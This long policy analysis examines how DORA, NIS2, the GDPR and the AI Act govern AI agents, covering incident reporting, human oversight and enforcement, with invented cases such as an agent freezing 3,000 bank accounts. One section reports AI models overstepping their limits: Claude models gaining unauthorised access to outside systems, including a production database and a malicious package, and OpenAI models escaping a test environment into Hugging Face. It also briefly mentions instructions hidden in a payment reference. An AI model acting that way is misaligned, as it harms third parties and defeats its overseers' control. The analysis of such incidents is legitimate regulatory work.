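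These proposals are plausible, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test them. It tested a fairer model instead, which reduced gender discrimination without any change to the human's role. That is a reason to fix the agent first rather than rely on a reviewer to compensate for its faults. The Parliament Magazine article calls for mandatory tests of human oversight, which would at least show whether a particular arrangement works before a bank relies on it.

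Human review seems most promising when the reviewer can get information the agent lacks, as in Uber's interview with the fourth driver. In a ten-minute phone call, a reviewer could learn that an applicant never had the debts listed in the file. The two reviewers in the invented example could make 84 such calls a day, but the bank would need four to call all 150 people the agent proposes to refuse.

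## Who must report when an agent causes harm without a security breach

In the invented example, the reviewers who check all 600 decisions miss about 12 wrongful refusals a day, or 240 over 20 working days. If the bank later discovers the mistake, it must correct the data it holds on these people, but in December 2026 it probably doesn't have to tell any authority. If a thief had copied the same 240 files, the bank would normally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours.

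All four laws require incident reporting. Whether a bank must report its agent's mistakes depends on how each law defines an incident, and most definitions were written with failing or insecure systems in mind.

### Four duties and their deadlines

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | To whom | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major ICT-related incident or, for banks and payment companies, a major payment-related incident | The financial firm | Its financial supervisor | First report within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it; second within 72 hours of the first; final within a month of the second |
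| NIS2 | A significant incident, which causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | The essential or important entity | The national cyber incident response team or authority | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness; fuller report within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The controller | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours from awareness for the authority; without undue delay for the people affected |
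| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider | The market surveillance authority | 15 days from awareness; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the DORA deadlines, which depend partly on how quickly the bank decides that an incident is major. If that decision takes more than 24 hours, the bank must send the first report within four hours of making it.

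Suppliers and users also have reporting duties. A company that processes data for the bank must tell the bank about a breach without undue delay. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. The software company that sold the loan agent may need this notice because it may never see the letters the agent sends.

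Reporting deadlines generally run from when an organisation becomes aware of the incident, and with an agent that can take a long time. A server failure sets off alarms. But if a bank's loan agent rejects an applicant because it mistook them for someone else, the applicant gets the standard rejection letter, and the bank may notice only if several applicants complain.

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists this duty alongside testing and security measures. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines similar to those in Article 73 and a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Article 55 duty already applies, so the developer of the model inside the loan agent might have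 to report a serious incident before the bank or the agent's provider has any such duty. But the developer would first have to find out about the incident, and the evidence is in the bank's files.

### What counts as an incident

Under DORA's general definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)595*, an ICT-related incident is an unplanned event that "compromises the security of the network and information systems" and also harms data or the firm's services. An event that harms services without compromising security therefore does not meet the definition.

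However, "security" in DORA covers accidents as well as attacks. DORA uses the NIS2 definition, which is the ability of systems to resist any event that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A bank therefore has an ICT-related incident if a faulty software update takes down online banking or an agent deletes the customer database by mistake.

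The 240 wrongful refusals are different because the lending service was available throughout and every applicant got an answer. The best argument for calling this an incident is that the agent put a stranger's debts in an applicant's file, which damaged the integrity of the data. But *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets out when an incident is major, describes a loss of integrity as a "non-authorised modification of data that has rendered it inaccurate or incomplete", and the agent was authorised to write to the file. A supervisor could reply that the bank never authorised it to write false data, but on that reading every typing error by a clerk would be an incident. The bank could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

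For banks and payment companies, DORA has a wider definition that also covers unplanned events that harm payment-related data or services, "whether ICT-related or not", even without a compromise of security. The European Union (2023) moved these companies' reports from payment law to DORA because it wanted a single system for all operational and security incidents involving payments. An agent that stops customers from paying can therefore cause a reportable incident even if every system works as designed.

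NIS2 also covers incidents that involve no security breach. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that network and information systems provide. If a telecoms company's agent wrongly cuts off 3,000 phone lines, that is an incident because the service is unavailable to those customers. The outage that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused would also fit the definition if it affected a European cloud service. Under the Commission's 2024 rules for cloud companies, an incident is significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. But if the telecoms company's agent wrongly refuses 3,000 people a contract, the phone network is unaffected, and NIS2 probably doesn't require a report.

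The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Because this covers accidents, data protection authorities treat an email to the wrong customer as a breach, and it makes little difference whether an employee or an agent sent it. But misusing personal data is not by itself a breach under this definition. A bank that finds out it has been breaking Article 22 for a year must stop and may face a fine or claims for compensation, but the GDPR doesn't generally require it to report itself.

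### The AI Act's test and its exceptions

The AI Act starts from the harm. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment.

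None of these requires a security breach. Read literally, the item on fundamental rights is broad, because the GDPR is a law intended to protect fundamental rights. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a loan agent may cause a serious incident each time it rejects someone because of a stranger's debts.

The Commission had to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025 and published a draft that September. The draft takes a narrower view and counts an infringement of fundamental rights only if it is a significant interference on a large scale. Its examples include credit scoring that excludes people because of their names or neighbourhoods. It also treats a system as indirectly causing harm if the harm results from a decision that a person based on the system's output, so a bank couldn't avoid reporting on the grounds that an officer made the final decision.

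A scale threshold is sensible, since authorities could do little with a separate report on every wrong credit record. But it leaves the bank to judge whether 240 people are enough. That number may be enough if most of them have foreign surnames, but may not be if the only thing they share is that each was confused with a namesake.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which is its biggest limit. An agent that pays invoices or writes code can do serious damage to property without its provider having to report under this article. The reporting duty, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, probably can't apply to a bank's agent before December 2027.

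Article 73(9) narrows the duty for providers of Annex III systems who are subject to other EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. Under the AI Act, they need to report only infringements of fundamental rights, which is meant to avoid duplicate reporting. A bank that builds its own loan agent would probably qualify, because it already reports under DORA. A software company that sells the same agent to banks is not a financial firm, so it would normally have to report all four kinds of harm unless another law, such as NIS2, applies to it.

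This creates a problem when the other law doesn't cover the event. Suppose a bank lets its loan agent end existing loans, and some customers lose their homes because the agent misjudged their finances. That could count as serious harm to property. If the bank built the agent, Article 73(9) would remove property harm as a ground for reporting, and DORA might not require a report either, because the systems worked and the agent had permission. The bank would then have to report only if the error was also a large enough infringement of a law protecting fundamental rights.

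A court could avoid this result by interpreting "equivalent" strictly, since DORA's duty is equivalent for outages and data leaks but hardly for homes lost through bad decisions. The bank would have a good reply, though, because the wording refers to the laws the provider is subject to and doesn't mention whether they cover the particular event.

### An invented example: 3,000 frozen accounts

Suppose a bank with 500,000 payment customers uses an agent to look for fraud. The agent has its own credentials and is allowed to freeze suspicious accounts. Early on Saturday 16 January 2027, it mistakes a batch of delayed salary payments for money laundering and freezes 3,000 accounts. Nobody has attacked the bank, and the agent has used only the permissions it was given.

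The AI Act's duty to report doesn't apply here, and probably wouldn't after December 2027 either. The credit assessment entry in Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the rest of the list doesn't cover freezing accounts.

DORA probably applies, because 3,000 people can't make payments. The freeze was arguably "unplanned", though the bank might object that it gave the agent this task. The bank planned to freeze only fraudsters' accounts, and it would be strange if a mass error stopped being an incident because the bank had automated the process.

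The next step is to decide whether the incident is major. To count as major, it must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation, such as payments. Without a malicious intrusion, it must also meet at least two of the thresholds in the European Commission's 2024 regulation.

| Criterion | Threshold | The 3,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | More than 10 percent of the service's customers or more than 100,000 of them, or more than 10 percent of average daily transactions by number or value, among other tests | Only 0.6 percent of customers, and probably too few transactions |
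| Reputation | Media coverage or repeated complaints from different customers, among other tests | Met once several customers complain |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for ICT services supporting critical or important functions | Met after 24 hours, and arguably after 2 |
| Geography | An impact in at least two member states | Depends on where the customers are |
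| Data | An impact on data that harms the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet legal requirements | Doubtful without a leak |
| Cost | More than €100,000 | Met if the incident costs more than about €33 per customer |

It is uncertain whether the freeze meets the downtime test, because the payment system works normally for everyone else. However, the regulation counts a service as down when it is "fully or partially unavailable" to clients, which describes the 3,000 customers' situation quite well. Costs include compensation, overtime and legal advice, and the bank must count likely costs as well as those it has already paid. The bank would therefore find it hard to argue that a freeze lasting all weekend was not major. If it reversed the freeze within an hour and few customers noticed, it would only need to record the incident internally.

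The agent would also cause a personal data breach if it emailed all 3,000 customers to explain the freeze and attached a spreadsheet with everyone's name, account number and supposed reason for suspicion. It had permission to send email, but nobody had authorised it to disclose this information to other customers. The breach would be serious because each recipient could see that the bank suspects the others of a crime.

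| Time | What happens | Which clock starts or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 16 January, 01:00 to 03:00 | The agent freezes the accounts and sends the emails | None |
| Saturday, 08:00 | Staff notice that many complaints have the same cause | DORA's 24-hour limit starts |
| Saturday, 12:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | Four hours remain for the first DORA report |
| Saturday, 14:00 | Staff discover the spreadsheet | The GDPR's 72 hours start |
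| Saturday, 16:00 | The bank sends the first DORA report | 72 hours remain for the second |
| Tuesday 19 January, 14:00 | | GDPR report due |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | The bank sends the second DORA report | One month remains for the final report |
| Friday 19 February | | Final DORA report due, if the second needed no update |

If a report falls due at the weekend, some smaller financial firms may send it by noon on the next working day, but banks don't get this extra time for their first two reports. The bank must also tell customers without undue delay about the freeze, under DORA, and about the leak, under the GDPR.

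Without the leak, it is less clear whether the GDPR requires a report. The freeze changed data about the customers and may have locked them out of their online accounts. Data protection authorities regard even a temporary loss of access to data as a possible breach, but only if it results from a breach of security, and the bank could argue that its security worked. A cautious bank would document its reasoning, because the freeze may have caused some customers to miss a rent payment.

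If the agent instead freezes savings accounts that customers can't use for payments, the wider definition for payment services may not apply, and the bank has to ask whether the freeze compromised the security of its systems. If a criminal caused the freeze by hiding instructions in a payment reference, the incident may be major without meeting two thresholds, because a successful, malicious and unauthorised intrusion that may lead to data losses is enough. Whether such an attack counts as an intrusion is debatable, because the criminal never logs in and the agent uses its own credentials, but I would be surprised if a supervisor accepted that as a reason not to report.

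The agent might also freeze 50 accounts a night instead of 3,000 at once. Under DORA, incidents that happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause count as one major incident if together they meet the criteria. Most firms must check for such recurring incidents every month. This rule is useful for agents that drift, since they tend to cause small harms often. It doesn't cover the 240 wrongful loan refusals, because the refusals don't count as incidents.

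### Claude's actions on real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed two sets of events that are useful for testing these definitions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

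The other set, which Anthropic reported in October, consists of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

The analysis that follows is hypothetical. It assumes that European law applied to everyone involved, which the disclosures do not establish.

For the organisations whose systems Claude entered, the September cases are ordinary security incidents. If the production database contained personal data, its owner had a personal data breach and would have had 72 hours to report it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. An energy or telecoms company would also have had to report under NIS2 if the intrusion could have caused severe disruption or considerable damage. DORA requires banks to report major incidents, but an intrusion that may lead to data losses is automatically major only if it is malicious. It is unclear whether Claude's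 intrusion was malicious, because Claude had been told that the target was not real and nobody intended to harm its owner. A bank would probably have treated it as malicious anyway, since it would have looked like any other attack.

These organisations could report only what they knew about. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it and Anthropic found it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. It notified everyone affected, but if an owner hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, its reporting deadline would not have started for seven months.

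It is less clear whether Anthropic had to report. The tests were not a high-risk use under Annex III, so Article 73 would not have applied. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists four harms, and unauthorised access is not one of them. The code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, fills part of this gap by requiring serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days. Anthropic might have argued, at least for the case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. However, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which weakens that argument because the tests had reached the real world.

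The company that built the test environment would have had the fewest duties, even though Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration in this third party's environment. NIS2 would have required the company to report only if it was a covered entity and the incident had compromised its own data or services.

The October events are closer to harm without a security breach. Suppose an agent submits false information through a form on a public website. The site accepts it, as it would from any visitor, and continues to work. No one has gained access to anything, and no personal data has leaked. The website's owner would probably have no incident under NIS2 or the GDPR, even if its staff spent days following up the false information. The model's developer would have to report only if the action led to one of the serious harms in the AI Act. People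 may learn of such an event only if the developer discloses it voluntarily, as Anthropic did.

### One report instead of several

In the Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus bill on data, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have run a single European entry point for incident reports. Companies would have used it to report under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the laws on electronic identification and critical entities. One submission could have satisfied several of these laws, so the bank in the example could have reported the freeze and the leak together.

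*Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, by Pisonero Hernández, reported that several governments objected to the system because they considered it complex and feared risks to information security and national security. The security concern is understandable, since a database of recent security failures across Europe would be an attractive target.

The Council's compromise text of May 2026 therefore gave the task to the member states. Each would have 30 months, instead of the 18 in the Commission's proposal, to set up a national entry point that passes reports on to all the relevant authorities. ENISA would not be allowed to receive reports. It would only run an information point that helps companies find out which duties apply and directs them to the right national entry point. In June, the presidency added a plan for ENISA to develop open-source software that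 governments could use, according to the Council of the EU.

Germany objected even to this. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), it called a national single entry point modelled on the European one "not acceptable", while Czechia welcomed the flexibility of the new text. Businesses wanted more centralisation, and FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) asked for one harmonised mechanism to replace "27 fragmented contact points".

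The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the governments kept the national model in their October mandate, along with the European information point and provisions on harmonised and cross-border reporting. A bank that operates in one country would get most of the benefit of the original plan, but a telecoms group with subsidiaries in five countries might still have to use five entry points.

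The bill would also raise the threshold for reporting personal data breaches. At present, a controller must report a breach unless it is unlikely to cause any risk. Under the October mandate, a controller would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Council's May text kept the 72-hour deadline so that authorities would hear quickly about leaks of highly sensitive data, but the presidency gave up that deadline in June after several governments asked for more simplification.

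For the leaked spreadsheet, this would only move the deadline from Tuesday to Wednesday afternoon, because the risk to the customers is surely high. It would matter more if the agent sent one customer's address to one wrong recipient every week. The bank might decide that none of these leaks involves a high risk and report none of them. It would still have to document each one, and the authority could ask for the records, but only if it had a reason to. The GDPR has no counterpart to DORA's rule on adding up recurring incidents, so a fault that leaks a little data each time could go unreported for longer than it would today.

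None of these changes would add a duty to report harm that occurs without a security breach. An entry point changes where a company sends a report and how many forms it fills in, but the company must still decide under each law whether it has anything to report. The 240 wrongly rejected applicants would not appear on any of the merged forms, and authorities would learn less about agents' mistakes under the higher GDPR threshold.

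The May text would require the Commission to report on common definitions, thresholds and deadlines within six months of the law's entry into force, and ENISA would then write guidelines. This review would be a good opportunity to consider whether a company should report an automated process that harms many people while working within its permissions. But it would cover only the five laws that share the entry point. The AI Act, whose definition starts from harm to people, is not one of them.

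## Which law limits agents in practice

The bank's loan agent is subject to more rules than most agents, so considering it alone would overstate how much European law restricts them. Four other agents make the comparison fairer. A machinery manufacturer with 300 employees uses an agent to rank job applicants and reject the weakest. The bank uses a second agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. An electricity network operator uses one to monitor transformers, schedule repairs and disconnect equipment that is about to fail. A private person uses a shopping agent to compare offers and buy things.

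For each agent, the tables below show whether a person must approve its actions beforehand, whether a person must be able to stop it, whether someone must limit its access to data and systems, and whether anyone must explain its actions to the people affected.

### December 2026

| Agent | Approval beforehand | Ability to stop it | Limits on access | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
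| Lending | Yes, unless an exception to Article 22 applies | Yes, in effect (DORA) | Yes (DORA, GDPR) | Yes, if the decision was solely automated (GDPR) |
| Recruitment | Yes for rejections, unless an exception to Article 22 applies | Not expressly | Yes (NIS2, GDPR) | Yes, if the decision was solely automated (GDPR) |
| Invoice payment | No | Yes, in effect (DORA) | Yes (DORA) | No |
| Grid maintenance | No | Not expressly | Yes (NIS2) | No |
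| Shopping | No, though payment law usually requires the owner to confirm | No | Not by the owner | No |

Article 22 of the GDPR is the only provision marked "yes" in the approval column, and it has important exceptions. A manufacturer that gets forty applications per job would struggle to rely on the contract exception.

All four business agents need limits on their access, although each company largely decides how much access its agent's task requires. The manufacturer's obligations also depend on what it makes, because NIS2 covers makers of machinery, vehicles and electronics but not furniture. A furniture maker of the same size would have to protect applicants' data under the GDPR, but neither NIS2 nor DORA would require it to control the agent's access to anything else.

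DORA sets almost all the practical limits on the invoice agent, but it is easy to overlook. The taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues lists the GDPR, the AI Act and the securities directive MiFID II for finance agents, but not DORA. Their paper is for providers, and DORA binds the bank. A software company that relied on the list could sell a bank an agent that the bank may not lawfully connect to its payment system.

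"In effect" means that DORA requires the bank to be able to cut off a system that causes trouble, but doesn't require it to give the lending officer a stop button. NIS2 requires the manufacturer and the electricity operator to handle incidents. They could hardly do this if nobody could switch the agent off, but the directive lets them choose the method.

### December 2027

The second table assumes that each agent goes into service after 2 December 2027, so that the grace period doesn't apply, and that Article 22 still has its present wording.

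| Agent | Approval beforehand | Ability to stop it | Limits on access | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Yes, unless an exception to Article 22 applies | Yes, expressly (AI Act) | Yes (DORA, GDPR, AI Act) | Yes, even if a person took part (AI Act) |
| Recruitment | Yes for rejections, unless an exception to Article 22 applies | Yes, expressly (AI Act) | Yes (NIS2, GDPR, AI Act) | Yes, even if a person took part (AI Act) |
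| Invoice payment | No | Yes, in effect (DORA) | Yes (DORA) | No |
| Grid maintenance | No | Yes, expressly (AI Act) | Yes (NIS2, AI Act) | No |
| Shopping | No, though payment law usually requires the owner to confirm | No | Not by the owner | No |

Eight of the twenty cells differ, all because the AI Act's high-risk duties will then apply. In three of the eight, those duties only add another legal basis for access limits that already exist.

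The biggest change is for the recruitment agent. In 2026, no law expressly requires the manufacturer to have someone who can halt the agent if, one Friday evening, it starts rejecting everyone with a gap in their CV. From December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties will require this. The manufacturer will also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant will then be able to ask what part the agent played, even if a manager made the final choice.

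Loan applicants gain less, because the revised Consumer Credit Directive already entitles them to an explanation when a person took part in an automated assessment. The bank gets more paperwork. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has drafted a template for the fundamental-rights assessment, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The bank will have to use the template once it is final.

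The maintenance agent's row changes only if the agent is a safety component, meaning roughly that it directly protects the grid or people's safety. An agent that disconnects failing transformers probably qualifies, but one that only schedules repair crews and orders parts probably doesn't. Nobody has to approve each disconnection, even if the agent is a safety component. If a faulty sensor leads the agent to cut power to a street, the residents have no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, which excludes critical infrastructure.

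The approval column doesn't change, though its requirements could loosen if the Council's draft recital on the contract exception becomes law by the end of 2027. The bank would then have a stronger argument for letting its agent decide alone, at about the time the AI Act starts requiring it to supervise the agent.

### Agents that fall between the laws

The invoice and shopping agents have the same answers in both tables, but neither example shows how little law can apply to an agent. A furniture maker's purchasing agent, for example, might drop a small supplier after misreading its delivery records. The supplier depends on the furniture maker for most of its sales, but as a limited company it has no rights under the GDPR. Choosing suppliers is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the furniture maker is outside both DORA and NIS2. The supplier may have a claim under its contract, but probably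 not if the contract allowed the furniture maker to stop ordering at any time.

A seller on an online marketplace is better protected. The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users requires a marketplace that suspends a seller to give reasons, even if the seller is a company and an agent made the decision. The Commission proposed repealing that regulation in the same bill that would amend Article 22.

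Another gap affects small firms outside the listed sectors. Suppose a web design firm with 20 employees gives a coding agent the passwords to its clients' websites, and the agent deletes fifteen online shops. The firm is normally too small to fall under NIS2. Writing code is not a high-risk use, and DORA doesn't apply. If customer records are lost, the firm has duties under the GDPR, but only for those records. Contract law governs the shop owners' lost sales. A cloud company large enough to fall under NIS2 would have to limit the same agent's access.

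Private users have the fewest duties. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the AI Act. The owner of the shopping agent can therefore give it full access to their email, including messages from friends who have not agreed, without doing an impact assessment or planning how to stop the agent.

The company behind the agent still has duties. The GDPR applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing, and the AI Act's transparency rules normally require the developer to design the agent so that a shop assistant it phones is told the caller is a machine. If the owner is a freelance photographer who also has the agent write to clients, they become a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act for that work, but not for their grocery shopping.

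The household exemption also has limits. The Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it does not cover publishing personal data on the internet for anyone to read. *Norwegian DPA fines private individual for credit check*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, reports that the Norwegian authority fined a private individual in October 2026 over a credit check and the publication of personal data. The notice does not indicate that an agent was involved, but by the same reasoning, a private person whose agent publishes an attack on a named volunteer could not safely rely on the exemption, even if they never told the agent to write it.

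### Fines for automated decisions

A rule that nobody enforces may not limit an agent much. Authorities have enforced the GDPR's rules on automated decisions several times, mostly against lenders and delivery or ride-hailing platforms.

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. The company had used software that rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), it failed to give the customers an adequate explanation when they asked for one. The fine was for this failure, not for automating the refusals. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had worked to improve how it handled such requests, and the company accepted the fine.

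The Berlin authority had fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023 over another automated credit card refusal. For this fine, Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists breaches of the duties to be transparent, provide information about the logic involved and offer safeguards such as human intervention. The case resembles *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the rejected customer also had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). People with good credit may be the most likely to complain because they have the most reason to suspect a mistake.

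Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group. The first fine, in 2021, was €2.6 million. Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023) lists the failings: the company did not explain its system to couriers, had no suitable safeguards for the accuracy and fairness of their ratings, and had no procedure for obtaining human intervention.

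The second fine, in November 2024, was €5 million and concerned the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that, among other things, the company sent standardised messages to couriers whose accounts it deactivated or blocked. Enforcement Tracker lists over a dozen provisions as the legal basis, including Article 22(3) on human intervention, so there is no way to tell how much of the fine was for automated decisions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho said it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay a reduced sum, and that it got another 90 days to comply because the changes were technically complex.

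The Garante also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy* cites the lack of transparency in the algorithms that managed about 8,000 riders, along with excessive location tracking.

Most of these decisions penalise companies for failing to provide safeguards, such as an explanation of the automated decision or a way to contest it. Two treat the automation itself as unlawful. In September 2025, the Austrian authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had breached Article 22 with automated scores that led an energy supplier to refuse a customer. The authority immediately restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The case applies the reasoning of *SCHUFA* to a company that, like the scoring agent in a chain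 of agents, did not deal with the customer directly.

The other is the €825 million fine on Uber in August 2026. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that the Dutch authority found Uber had automatically and permanently deactivated drivers with persistently low ratings. This contradicts Uber's statement that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

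None of these cases appears to have involved an AI agent. The software scored people, applied rules or managed deliveries, but did not plan its own steps. The decisions are still good evidence of how authorities would treat the lending and recruitment agents, because whether Article 22 applies doesn't depend on the technology, but they are not evidence of how authorities would treat the other three agents.

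They also show how slow enforcement can be. The drivers complained to the French authority in 2020 about a practice that began in 2018, and the fine came in 2026. At that pace, a job applicant who complained about a recruitment agent today might wait until 2032, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the agent several times by then. The Austrian case, however, took only 13 months.

### Enforcement of DORA and NIS2

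Much less public information is available about enforcement of DORA and NIS2. People who lose a loan or a job have a reason to complain, but the public cannot see that a bank's invoice agent has too many permissions. Financial supervisors tend to deal with such weaknesses in confidential inspections and letters. DORA requires them to publish final penalties, but they may withhold the company's name or delay publication. DORA has applied only since January 2025, which leaves little time for an inspection, a penalty and an appeal. The scarcity of public cases is therefore weak evidence of whether banks comply.

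The most visible enforcement of NIS2 has been against governments. In November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states for not reporting that they had fully written the directive into national law. In May 2025 it sent 19 of them a reasoned opinion, the last step before it can take a country to the Court of Justice. Germany's law entered into force only in December 2025, almost 14 months late. Authorities can't fine an electricity operator under NIS2 until their country has such a law, so the "yes" for the maintenance agent's access limits depends on the country.

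Where national laws are in place, they must set the maximum fine for an essential entity to at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority would probably learn of a badly restricted maintenance agent only after an outage or during an inspection.

### The AI Act since August 2026

The AI Act has produced the first enforcement activity that clearly concerns agents, but this activity targets the developers of the models inside them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

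The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. A bank that can't get the information it needs about the model in its loan agent can now at least report this to the Office.

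The AI Office then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had disclosed Claude's intrusions into outside systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office formally asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices.

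In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had therefore announced neither a formal investigation nor a fine in these cases.

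It is also unclear whether the Commission would win. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had doubted in October that the Act covers this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

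A fine would give developers a strong reason to contain their models better, but it wouldn't change any table cell for the five agents. Market surveillance authorities can't enforce the high-risk duties on lending, recruitment or grid agents until December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that authorities will be ready even then, because supervising agents takes deep technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for, and because the split between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention. The European Commission seems aware of the need for expertise, as it mentions a recent call for tenders for technical assistance that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

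### What companies have changed

There is little good evidence that European law has changed how much companies let their agents do. The clearest changes came after an authority intervened. Uber stopped the practices it was fined for, and the Hamburg company improved its explanations. Both changes affected automated decisions about people, and the Hamburg company may well have kept making those decisions automatically.

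Surveys by compliance vendors and consultancies are weak evidence, because the firms that publish them sell help with compliance. Even if a company truthfully answers that it "has introduced human oversight", it may not have removed any of an agent's permissions or given reviewers enough time. A record of an agent's permissions and approval steps before and after a law began to apply, with the reasons for each change, would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish such records.

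Product terms offer a few hints about which law limits agents. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, employment and critical infrastructure. These areas closely resemble the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act may have influenced the policies. But the policies applied worldwide, and the risk of American lawsuits would have been reason enough to adopt them. They were also stricter than the AI Act, which doesn't require a person to review each decision. Outsiders can't easily tell how often OpenAI checks whether customers comply.

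Christine Lagarde's remark that most banks' uses of AI still involve limited autonomy is also hard to interpret. Banks may be holding back because of DORA and Article 22, or because they don't yet trust the agents. If the reason is lack of trust, banks could give agents more autonomy as trust grows, even if the law stays the same.

### Limits other than these four laws

Law matters most where an agent harms someone other than the company that chose its permissions, because a company already has good reason to restrict an agent that could lose the company's money. If the invoice agent pays €4,000 to a fraudster, the bank will normally bear the loss unless it can recover the money or its contract makes the software supplier pay. The bank would therefore set a payment limit even if DORA did not exist. It has much less reason to restrict the lending agent. When that agent wrongly refuses a creditworthy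 applicant, the bank loses a little interest and probably never finds out, while the applicant may lose a home.

Liability is supposed to correct this by making companies pay for harm to others. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination.

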